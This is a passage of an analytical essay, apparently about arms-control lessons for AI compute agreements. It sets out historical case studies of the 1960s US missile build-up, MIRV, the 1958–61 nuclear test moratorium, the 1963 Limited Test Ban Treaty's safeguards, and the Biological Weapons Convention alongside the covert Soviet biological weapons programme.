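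Acharya and Ramsay thought that their model resembled the crisis of 1914 more than that of 1939, when one side really was dissatisfied with the existing order. They also looked only at messages that require no sacrifice from the sender, and they suspected that messages requiring one would work in many situations. For A and B, that would mean scrapping chips or letting the other side's inspectors count them.

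## The American missile build-up of the 1960s

By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and another 656 missiles aboard 41 Polaris submarines. It had expanded both programmes while many officials expected the Soviet Union to take a long lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and it continued them after its own intelligence agencies found that no such lead existed. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, came to believe that cautious planning by each side had led the other to build more, though others think he misread what happened.

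### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful flight of an ICBM, and the first Sputnik satellites followed within weeks. American intelligence agencies responded with a special estimate, in which they judged that the Soviet test programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort. A CIA history (1975) treats this estimate as the start of the "missile gap" controversy.

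In August 1960, when American intelligence agencies agreed the estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. They also had no direct evidence of how fast Soviet factories were making missiles. So they reasoned from Soviet strategic ideas and production habits, and from what Soviet planners might want. They calculated how many missiles a surprise attack on American bomber bases would take, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be reliable.

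The agencies disagreed about how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have, and the table gives each agency's forecast. The 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum.

| Forecaster | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
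| Agreed estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Two footnotes to the 1960 estimate show why the figures differed so much. The Army's intelligence chief pointed out that much of the evidence was negative, meaning that the agencies had looked for missiles and not found them. Dismissing this evidence as insufficient, he wrote, led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart argued that Soviet rulers would want enough missiles to force their will on the United States or destroy it. He was using the deterrence model to predict the number of launchers, although nobody could observe Soviet motives.

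Better intelligence, including photographs, settled most of the argument in late 1961. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the September 1961 estimate, concluded that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States. Its first ICBM had probably been too cumbersome to deploy in quantity, so Soviet leaders had apparently decided to wait for a smaller one, while their propaganda suggested a large force. A later National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. The lowest of the 1960 forecasts was therefore the most accurate, though it still ran about a year ahead of the actual build-up.

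### The programme that went ahead

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. As president he sped up the Polaris programme in January 1961 and again in March, months before the September estimate. According to Deborah Shapley's biography *Promise and Power*, McNamara was briefed in his first weeks at the Pentagon on a study which had calculated that 200 Polaris missiles would permanently deter a Soviet attack. On the advice of strategists from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, he decided that the United States needed more than this minimum.

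The discovery that the gap did not exist made little difference to the plans. Spending on strategic forces peaked at $11.2 billion in fiscal 1962, which began in July 1961, according to Richard Whalen's *Fortune* article *The Shifting Equation of Nuclear Defense* (1967). In December 1962, more than a year after the September estimate, McNamara told Kennedy that because it was uncertain how many weapons the country needed, his recommendation was to "take that requirement and double it and buy it". Michael Krepon quotes the transcript in *Action, Reaction* (2014).

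The September estimate helps to explain why the low count reassured so few people. According to the estimate, the Soviet Union could feasibly add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. The existing number of launchers was therefore of little use to planners preparing for what the Soviet Union could build.

In 1967 the United States had 1,710 missiles, including 54 older Titan IIs, and about 600 bombers. McNamara said that year that 400 American weapons of about a megaton each, if delivered, would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 such weapons.

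The growth did stop, even though McNamara's rule of doubling the requirement amounts to an overestimate factor of 2, well above the 1.25 beyond which the reserves in the worked example grew without limit. The United States settled at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and its strategic spending fell to 6.8 billion dollars by fiscal 1966. McNamara twice overrode the Joint Chiefs of Staff when they wanted a large missile defence as well.

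### McNamara's San Francisco speech

McNamara explained his view of the arms race to news editors in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. His speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), defined deterrence as the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after absorbing a surprise attack. He argued that because a failure of deterrence would be fatal, American planners had to be conservative about both what an aggressor could do and what it intended. Security depended, he said, on "assuming a worst plausible case". He did not think the Soviet Union was trying to acquire the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but he called the question irrelevant in a sense, because American forces would be sized to survive such a strike anyway.

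Soviet planners would reason the same way and size their forces against the American ones. McNamara therefore expected even "realistically potential actions" on one side to trigger reactions on the other, sustaining the build-up "whatever be their intentions, whatever be our intentions". Krepon calls McNamara's statement the best definition of the "action-reaction" syndrome. As in Kydd's model, neither side has to misjudge the other for this to happen.

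McNamara's example was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), an interceptor meant to shoot down incoming warheads. A "heavy" defence of the whole country would cost about 40 billion dollars. As Bernard Gwertzman (1967) reported in the *Washington Star*, he said an attacker could defeat any such system by sending more warheads, or dummy warheads, than the defender had interceptors. The Soviet Union would do so, and both countries would have spent a fortune without becoming any safer.

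This argument left McNamara in an awkward position. If governments should plan for the worst plausible case, each is right to keep building weapons even though this makes both poorer, and only an agreement can release them. McNamara wanted an agreement, and at the Glassboro summit that June he had put the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who replied that there was nothing provocative about building a defence. Kosygin failed to see that his interceptors could look threatening, as Grey had with the British navy. In the San Francisco speech, McNamara explained why missile defences set off arms races, then announced a "thin" one costing 5 billion dollars, aimed at the small force that China was expected to have in the 1970s. He admitted that there would be strong pressure to expand it.

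### Wohlstetter's count

Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist whose work had shaped American nuclear policy, thought the action-reaction thesis was factually wrong. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) he tested the common claim that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. He collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements between 1962 and 1972, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed. Each forecast was a range, whose low end never exceeded the true figure and whose midpoint exceeded it twice. Even the high end, which was supposed to be above anything in the intelligence estimates, reached the true figure only nine times.

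The midpoint of the ICBM forecasts averaged two-thirds of the eventual number, and part of that number was already standing or under construction when the Secretary made the forecast. If only launchers not yet started are counted, the Soviet Union built about three times as many as forecast. McNamara said in 1965 that the Soviet leaders were not trying to match the American force, but their ICBM force grew from 340 launchers to 720 in the year to October 1967, and by 1972 it was larger than the American one.

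Wohlstetter accepted that the ICBM forecasts of the missile gap years had been too high, but pointed out that the agencies had underestimated shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as much. The estimates partly support him. In 1960 the agencies expected about 250 medium-range launchers in mid-1963, and a year later they expected 350 to 450 medium- and intermediate-range launchers.

His count begins in 1962, after the gap had closed, so it cannot rule out that fear of Soviet missiles influenced the decisions of 1961. The United States may have overestimated the Soviet force when it was planning its own and underestimated it while the Soviet Union was catching up. A planner who had prepared for the worst plausible case in 1961 would have been about right six years later. The September estimate's high figure for mid-1963 was 125 launchers. Adding the highest feasible rate, 150 a year,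 gives 725 for mid-1967, and the Soviet Union had 720 that October.

It is hard to say whether that vindicates the planner, because the Soviet programme may have been a response to the American one. Soviet leaders had just backed down over Cuba, with fewer than 75 ICBMs against a rapidly growing American force, so they had reason to build even if they wanted only safety. But they kept building after the American force had levelled off, as the deterrence model would predict of an expansionist state. Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense, remarked that the Soviets built up both when the Americans did and when the Americans slowed down. A country catching up from far behind would look the same as one seeking superiority until it reached parity. Wohlstetter's forecasts were American estimates of numbers, so they cannot show which kind of country the Soviet Union was.

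Wohlstetter also objected to the logic. Exaggerating a threat need not make a government build more, since a threat that looks overwhelming can make a response seem pointless. McNamara had used this argument against the heavy missile defence. Cost also limits a build-up. A 1958 study by the National Planning Association had supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then want half a million missiles to destroy those. Wohlstetter noted that half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product, and that a government with other things to pay for would give up long before then. This is Richardson's restraint of fatigue and expense, and in the 1960s it was evidently strong. Wohlstetter preferred to call the process "muffled, lagged and very complex", a description he took from others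 who had studied it.

The dispute continues. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, attacked the idea that modernising US nuclear forces would set off another spiral, a claim it said had again become common.

### Interests at home

Domestic politics may explain much of the American programme that rivalry does not. An essay in *The New York Review of Books* argued that McNamara surrendered to Kennedy over the missile gap and to President Lyndon Johnson over missile defence, and that both times military and industrial interests prevailed over real considerations of security. Morton Halperin's *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972) looked for the source of the thin defence in the bureaucracy and domestic politics, and called the San Francisco speech the most puzzling event in the story. The Joint Chiefs had unanimously recommended deployment, and many members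 of Congress were demanding it. Justifying the defence by the threat from China gave McNamara a way to satisfy them without starting the race with Moscow that he feared.

The 1960 forecasts also fit this account. The Air Force, which would operate the Minuteman and Titan missiles, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. McNamara told the broadcaster WGBH years later that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith but misread very limited data. When evidence is thin, officers can sincerely find the reading that suits their service the most convincing, and a rule of planning for the worst gives that reading extra weight.

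McNamara had raised a similar point in 1967, when he spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. Once a weapon works, he argued, there is pressure to buy far more of it than prudence requires. This pressure would exist even if the rival did nothing, so it is hard to reconcile with his claim that action and reaction fuel the race, unless both processes were at work.

### MIRV, a hedge that outlived its reason

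The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. *Time* compared it to a space bus that drops warheads off above the atmosphere. The main American argument for MIRV was that the extra warheads could overwhelm Soviet missile defences.

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow and a second system, near Leningrad and across the European part of the country, that could have been meant for missile defence or for shooting down aircraft. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara expected the Moscow system to have 16 to 32 launchers by 1967 or 1968. In December 1965 Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff summarised the intelligence on Soviet defences and saw no realistic threat to the United States, but added that "this isn't to say you shouldn't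 still be scared". The State Department's published record includes his note and later judgements that the second system was weak and no major threat to American retaliation.

The administration hedged anyway. Whalen reported that it had spent over a billion dollars on advanced warheads and on aids for getting past the defences. *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X*, a Defense Department draft of December 1966, states explicitly that the American programme was based on a "higher than expected" Soviet threat, and that the Pentagon speeded up Poseidon, the new submarine missile that would carry MIRVs, as a hedge against such a threat. The caution had some basis, since the draft also records that Soviet ICBM construction was running ahead of the previous year's intelligence forecast, though still within the higher-than-expected case.

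The weapons took years to develop, which strengthened the case for starting early. McNamara told Johnson that there was no sign of a Soviet MIRV programme, but that the United States might not see one until about three years before the missiles were deployed in force. A country that needs longer than that to develop a counter has to start before it has any evidence of the threat.

Yet Soviet defences may not have been the original reason for MIRV. Milton Leitenberg, in a study on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, dates the main decisions to the autumn of 1964, when the Pentagon chose to develop a MIRV for Minuteman and a larger submarine missile to carry one. He cites Defense Department testimony to Congress from 1968 and 1969 as very strong evidence that the aim was not to get through a Soviet ABM system. In its instructions that November, the Navy asked for better accuracy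 as well as multiple warheads. Destroying a missile in its silo requires much more accuracy than overwhelming a city's defences, so the instructions lend his view some support.

The United States began to deploy Minuteman III, the first missile with MIRVs, in 1970. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which prohibited nationwide missile defences and, after a later amendment, limited each country to one site with 100 interceptors. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress that the limits would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. But deployment of MIRVs continued. An Interim Agreement signed on the same day froze the number of launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.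 The United States could therefore go ahead with its plan for 500 Minuteman III missiles with up to three warheads each, which would raise the number of warheads on those missiles from 500 to as many as 1,500.

If MIRVs had been meant only to penetrate a nationwide defence, the treaty should have slowed the programme. It did not, so the government wanted MIRVs for other reasons, or it did not trust the Soviet Union to keep the treaty, or nobody could stop a weapon that already worked. The first explanation has the most direct evidence, in the testimony that Leitenberg cites, but the other two could also be true.

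The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with MIRVs on three new missiles. A partly declassified American history, *MIRV: A Brief History of Minuteman and Multiple Reentry Vehicles* (1976), asks whether the advantages of MIRVs could justify their cost to the Soviet Union when neither the United States nor China had extensive missile defences. Soviet officials could have asked the same about the American MIRVs on Minuteman III.

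MIRVs also made the balance more dangerous. Suppose that two states each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and that it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile has one warhead, a state that attacks with its whole force destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while its victim still has 500 missiles. With three warheads on each missile, 667 missiles are enough to destroy all 1,000 silos, and the attacker keeps 333. This gives each state a reason to strike first, which is the danger Jervis saw in a crisis. Missiles in submarines would survive such an attack, so neither country could count on disarming the other, but American officials still worried a good deal about their silos. The Defense Department's official history describes the larger and more accurate Soviet missiles, with their MIRVs, as an emerging threat to Minuteman. By 1983 Kissinger was calling the disproportion between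 warheads and launchers the principal cause of instability and recommending that multiple warheads be eliminated, according to *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*.

### The treaty and the hedge

The ABM Treaty survived the introduction of MIRVs, and the United States did not give notice of withdrawal until December 2001. MIRVs may even have helped to preserve the treaty. A country whose missiles could overwhelm a forbidden defence had less to lose if its rival secretly built one, so its trust threshold was lower. MIRVs did their harm to the balance of offensive missiles, which the treaty did not cover.

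The 1960s build-up is weaker evidence about agreements than about worst-case planning, because no agreement limited the missiles while the two countries were building them. Neither government could fear a breach, and the history does not show how Washington would have interpreted a Soviet reserve that a treaty allowed. The Soviet Union and the United States also had real conflicts over Europe and elsewhere, so the case is not a clean example of two states that wanted only security.

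The contest exposed a problem that any limit on countable objects will have. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, but it was much harder to see how many warheads each missile carried, and MIRVs could triple that number without adding a silo. The better training method in the worked example similarly increased what the same number of chips could do.

Paul Warnke, who later ran the American arms control agency, argued that negotiations can speed up the arms race before any agreement is reached. He thought that if a government bought unnecessary weapons to strengthen its negotiating position, the other side would only respond in a comparable way.

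## The nuclear test moratorium and the safeguards of the 1963 test ban

Nuclear tests, unlike the missiles of the 1960s, came under agreed limits twice. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing by informal promise from late 1958 until September 1961, and in 1963 they signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones. The United States hedged very little against a breakdown during the moratorium, but heavily and openly under the treaty. The moratorium collapsed in less than three years, while the treaty has lasted. Hedging may not explain the difference, because the two arrangements also differed in what they banned and how easy violations were to detect.

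### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. A week later Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union had kept testing after the talks began. The United States continued its suspension anyway, and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing.

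The moratorium had no treaty and no inspectors. Each government made its own promise and could change it. In 1959 the United States extended its suspension to 31 December, and Britain did the same. The next day, according to *Time*, the Soviet Union announced that it would not test again until another country did. Pressure to resume testing was already building in the United States. That autumn Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, argued on television that the country must not fall behind and could test underground.

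The Geneva talks had stalled over underground explosions, which seismographs could not always tell from earthquakes. On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, blamed Soviet experts for refusing to take seismic detection seriously. He said the moratorium would expire in two days and that the United States considered itself "free to resume" testing, though it would announce any resumption in advance. In the meantime, its laboratories would continue developing weapons.

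The declaration that the United States might test again brought inquiries about how ready it was to do so. The next day Bankhardt (1959) drafted a reply for the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American nuclear weapons. Readiness was declining, and within a month the Defense Department had decided that it could no longer justify keeping the Pacific test site ready to resume atmospheric or underwater tests within twelve months. The Commission planned to cut its contractors there from about 450 to 300, and the annual cost from 8.6 million dollars to about 5 million. It expected this to leave readiness much the same until the middle of 1961. William Ogle's history records that the United States dismantled most of its test infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific after 1958, so it had given up most of the means of resuming tests quickly.

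France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it carried out the first test on 1 September. According to newspaper reports in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, it exploded eleven devices in little more than two weeks. It carried out at least 45 tests in two months. Ogle's history says that fourteen were larger than a megaton and puts the biggest at 63 megatons (the Soviet figure was about 50). The Soviet Union appeared to have prepared the series carefully.

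The United States managed an underground test in Nevada on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did. Ogle's history describes the return to testing as technically agonising and very costly. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* counts a record 178 tests by the four nuclear powers in 1962.

### Was American restraint exploited?

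The deterrence model fits these events quite well. Soviet diplomats negotiated in Geneva while Soviet engineers prepared test sites. The United States had let its own sites decay, so the Soviet Union gained a months-long head start in atmospheric testing. President Kennedy concluded that the Soviet Union was to blame for fooling the Americans once, but that the Americans would be to blame if it happened again.

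On 7 September, a week after the Soviet Union resumed testing, American intelligence agencies thought that its leaders had decided to do so in late July, after many months of work on the test sites. They called this earlier work "contingent", according to the Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). By July or August the United States did not seem about to resume its own tests, and Soviet leaders had to choose whether to proceed "without the benefit of prior US resumption". This suggests that they would have preferred the Americans to go first.

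If so, the Soviet preparations began as a hedge. A Soviet planner in 1960 knew that the American president considered himself free to test, that prominent Americans wanted him to, and that a NATO ally was already testing. Preparing a site was a reasonable precaution for a state that wanted only security, and the United States did the same after 1963. But a government planning to break the moratorium would also have prepared a site. Because the work was secret, the Americans discovered it only when the tests began, and by then they could hardly have seen it as a precaution.

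The agencies listed two sets of motives for Soviet testing. The Soviet military wanted to test warheads for missile defence, probably its most urgent need, as well as very large and very small bombs. The other motive was Berlin, where the Soviet Union was pressing the West to accept a German peace treaty on Soviet terms. The CIA's copy of the estimate describes Moscow as facing new Western military preparations and little encouragement from Western diplomats. A fuller text, the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), adds that an air show, a halt to troop cuts and a larger defence budget had all failed to change Western attitudes, so testing must have looked like a more forceful signal.

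Premier Nikita Khrushchev gave a similar explanation but blamed the West. On 9 September he said that the Soviet Union had resumed testing only because the West was threatening war over Germany, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. In the same statement he rejected Kennedy's offer to ban tests in the atmosphere, which is hard to reconcile with having resumed reluctantly. He also left out that he had started the quarrel over Berlin. Still, Western firmness seems to have made the resumption more likely, as the spiral model would predict.

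Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) puts more weight on the deadlock over inspection. Soviet leaders opposed inspectors because spies might expose how far they had exaggerated their nuclear strength. That is plausible, given how small the Soviet missile force really was. A government that is weaker than it claims can have good reason to keep inspectors out, even if it is not cheating.

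The brief does not list American unreadiness among the Soviet motives. Unreadiness increased the benefit of going first, but there is little evidence that Soviet leaders counted on it. The delay also did the United States little harm. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, believed that the country could forgo atmospheric tests for the time being without endangering its security, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, wanted to follow the Soviet lead, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought security depended on doing so.

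It is also unclear what commitment the Soviet Union had broken. The American promise had lapsed at the end of 1959, leaving only a commitment to give notice. The Soviet promise lasted until another country tested, and France had tested four times. These terms gave an excuse to any government that wanted to leave the moratorium. The moratorium had also been fragile from the start because the weapons establishments were pressing to resume testing, as Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* points out.

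Even while the moratorium held, apparent Soviet compliance did little to reassure Washington. In April 1961, four months before the Soviet Union openly resumed testing, American agencies prepared an estimate of whether it was testing secretly, and nobody could rule out small underground explosions.

### The treaty and the four safeguards

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted more. In July 1963 the negotiators in Moscow gave up on banning underground tests, and they reached an agreement within two weeks. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows them underground if the radioactive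 debris stays within the testing country's borders.

Two-thirds of the Senate had to approve. The Joint Chiefs feared that the treaty would create "euphoria" and lead the country to drop its guard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. They made their support conditional on four safeguards:

- a comprehensive, aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests
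- modern weapons laboratories, with programmes that would attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required it or if the Soviet Union abrogated the treaty
- better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

The moratorium largely explains the safeguards attached to the 1963 test ban. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947–1997*, the Senate and the Joint Chiefs worried that ratification would again severely disrupt the country's nuclear capabilities.

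Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, who led the two parties in the Senate, asked the president to put the assurances in writing. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, promised to continue underground testing "vigorously and diligently" and to stay ready to test in the forbidden environments. He added that the United States could resume atmospheric testing "forthwith" if the Soviet Union violated the treaty. The letter won over Dirksen, and on 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Fifteen senators would have had to change sides to defeat it. The margin suggests that the treaty might have survived without some of the promises, but it would have lost votes if the Joint Chiefs had testified against it.

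The safeguards also helped make up for the treaty's lack of any provision for inspecting test preparations. Kennedy had said in February 1962 that an atmospheric ban would be "extremely vulnerable" without inspections to guard against a surprise like that of 1961. American readiness to resume testing could not prevent such a surprise, but it would shorten the Soviet head start.

### Staying ready for thirty years

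In March 1962 Kennedy had argued that such readiness was impossible to maintain. The best scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place, he said, and laboratories could not stay alert while they waited for another country to break an agreement. Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman from California, reminded him of this in a September 1963 letter. By then, though, underground testing was set to continue, so the laboratories would have real work to do while they waited.

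McNamara had put the cost of readiness at 200 million dollars. Hosmer (1963), a critic of the treaty, estimated in *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital* that all four safeguards would need a billion dollars of capital spending and another 250 million a year. His ambitious list included missile silos at both ends of a test range, twelve aircraft to sample radioactive air, and unmanned diagnostic ships whose crews would shelter in submarines nearby.

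On a more modest scale, the government fitted out three jets as flying laboratories in New Mexico and maintained rocket pads on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and a launch facility in Hawaii. By 1965 it could begin dropping test bombs from aircraft two months after an order to resume testing, and it held exercises to check that it could. With no atmospheric tests to observe, the scientists also used the jets to study solar eclipses.

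The two-month standard lasted about four years. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) describes the cuts that tight budgets and technical changes led to in October 1969. Contractor support fell by about half and the joint exercises stopped. Planners expected to need five to six months before the first tests of new devices and 12 to 14 months before high-altitude tests for the Spartan missile interceptor. The Commission also disposed of most of its Pacific support equipment and would have to find replacements if testing resumed.

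In 1976 President Gerald Ford replaced the pledge to be able to resume atmospheric tests "promptly" with a weaker one to maintain a "basic capability". *A Return to U.S. Atmospheric Tests* (1976), an article in the New Zealand student newspaper *Salient* that drew on congressional hearings, reported that the Johnston Atoll site cost 12 million dollars a year and could be ready in six months. The Joint Chiefs still judged readiness adequate in 1977, and a 1989 Pentagon audit described maintaining it as the atoll's main mission. Congress ended that mission in 1993 by forbidding any spending on the capability to test in the atmosphere.

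The Soviet response has to be inferred mainly from the government's actions. The Soviet Union completed its ratification on 10 October 1963, a month after Kennedy's letter became public. It did not leave the treaty over the aircraft and rocket pads, nor did it resume atmospheric tests when American readiness declined. A suspicious observer could have found grounds for concern in the stated goal, which, as *Salient* pointed out, allowed for a "national decision to return to testing" even without a Soviet violation.

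### Why the hedge did not wreck the treaty

An atmospheric test is very hard to hide. In September 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission announced at least one Soviet explosion on the day it happened, and Kennedy told the Senate that tests big enough to be significant ran a substantial risk of detection. A country that resumed testing would need a series of tests and then months of work to turn the results into better weapons, and its rivals would know from the first day. In the terms of the worked example, breakout took far longer than detection, so a victim with a working test site would lose little by waiting to see what the other side did.

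Underground testing reduced the temptation to cheat as well. The United States and the Soviet Union could develop nearly all the weapons they wanted within the treaty, and atmospheric tests became less valuable as underground methods improved. The National Security Archive notes that France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and that neither signed the treaty. French tests had helped give the Soviet Union a pretext to resume testing in 1961, but it had little use for one after 1963.

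The readiness programme was also public, and the treaty did not forbid it. Soviet officials could read in a presidential letter what the Americans would keep and why the Senate had insisted on it. The programme revealed little about American intentions, because a president needed it for ratification whether or not he meant to comply. A rocket pad on Johnston Atoll did no harm and did not breach the treaty unless someone fired a warhead from it, and the explosion would have been visible.

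The Soviet preparations of 1960 and 1961 lacked this openness, and they supported a series of tests that began within days of the announcement. But the physical work was of the same kind, which suggests that whether a hedge alarms the other side depends heavily on the rules around it and on how the other side learns of it.

The treaty's survival does not prove that readiness deterred anyone. Neither side had much reason to resume atmospheric testing once underground tests met its needs, so the treaty might have lasted just as long without the aircraft and atoll kept ready for tests. The readiness pledge's clearest contribution was political, because it helped win the votes and the generals' consent.

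### The cost of the underground programme

The promise to keep testing underground did more harm. The United States carried out nearly 700 tests between 1964 and 1992, and the Soviet Union nearly 500 between the treaty and 1990. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped both countries develop nuclear arms by making underground tests routine.

In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, credited the tests since 1963 with making Poseidon and Minuteman III possible. Without them, he said, the country would at best have had missiles a fraction as effective against defended targets. Both missiles carried MIRVs, so the testing programme accepted to secure the test ban sped up the arms race outside it. The physicist Leo Szilard had expected something like this in 1963, when he wrote to the *New York Herald Tribune* that vigorous underground testing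 would probably make the ban work against peace.

The safeguards also became an argument against a fuller ban. In March 1977, when President Jimmy Carter's administration was considering a ban on all tests, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called an aggressive underground programme essential "in keeping with the safeguards", according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). Asked a year later about a three-year ban, they still saw serious military risks, but thought new safeguards could offset some of these risks by assuring a return to testing when the ban expired. The programme had begun as insurance for a partial treaty, but it now had supporters whose interests a complete ban would threaten.

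Safeguards did help other treaties win Senate approval. In 1990 the Senate approved limits on the size of underground explosions by 98 votes to none, with a version of the 1963 safeguards attached. When President Bill Clinton sought approval for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, he offered six safeguards, and the Joint Chiefs supported ratification with them. But the treaty would have ended underground testing, the most valuable of the original safeguards, and in 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48.

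## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet weapons programme

The test ban of 1963 lasted partly because nobody could hide a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Biological weapons are far easier to hide, because a factory that grows anthrax for bombs needs much the same fermenters and sealed rooms as one that makes vaccines. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The United States had already renounced its own, but the Soviet Union had just approved a huge expansion of its programme, which it then denied for almost two decades. The case counts against the view that restraint reassures a rival.

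### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The United States then destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists and converted its weapons facilities to other uses. Britain had proposed a treaty that would ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the Americans. Milton Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the two governments cut on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft.

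The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins except for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. Because the ban is based on purpose rather than a list of germs, advances in biology have not made it obsolete. But a flask of plague bacteria can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in an identical one, depending on what its owners intend to do with it.

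American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept inspectors. The American negotiator, Leonard, called the Convention a "gentleman's agreement", according to Cross (2021). A party that suspects another of cheating can ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, still describes verification as an "elusive" layer of the regime in *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023).

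Washington could accept this because it thought biological weapons had little military use, and it still had its nuclear forces. A betrayal would have done it little harm, so its trust threshold was low. But its low opinion of the weapons also made the renunciation less convincing in Moscow. In Kydd's theory, a concession reassures only if it carries some risk, and giving up weapons that one's own generals do not value carries very little.

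### The programme behind the treaty

The Soviet programme dated from 1928, but by the late 1960s it was making little progress. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who worked in it, claimed that the military had considered closing it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits its revival to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Western scientists were learning to move genes between organisms and that Soviet biology was far behind after decades under the false doctrines of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. He urged the leadership to use the new techniques for weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological weapons directorate, supported the idea within the General Staff. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the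 Convention.

A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but reported to the military. It began work in about 1973. Alibek, its former first deputy chief, describes it in *Biohazard* as the hub of more than forty research, testing and manufacturing sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. A real civilian industry that made medicines, dietary supplements and protein from microbes gave it plausible cover. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health also had their own facilities. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, 65,000 people were involved in the programme over its 65 years.

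At least seven or eight of the factories existed mainly so that, on an order to prepare for a major war, they could start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. This part of the programme was a hedge in the sense used here, similar to a compute reserve. The rest of the programme went well beyond hedging. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, and it held stockpiles, all of which the Convention banned. Its scientists had also bred anthrax that resisted several drugs, and plague bacteria that standard medical tests missed until the disease was advanced.

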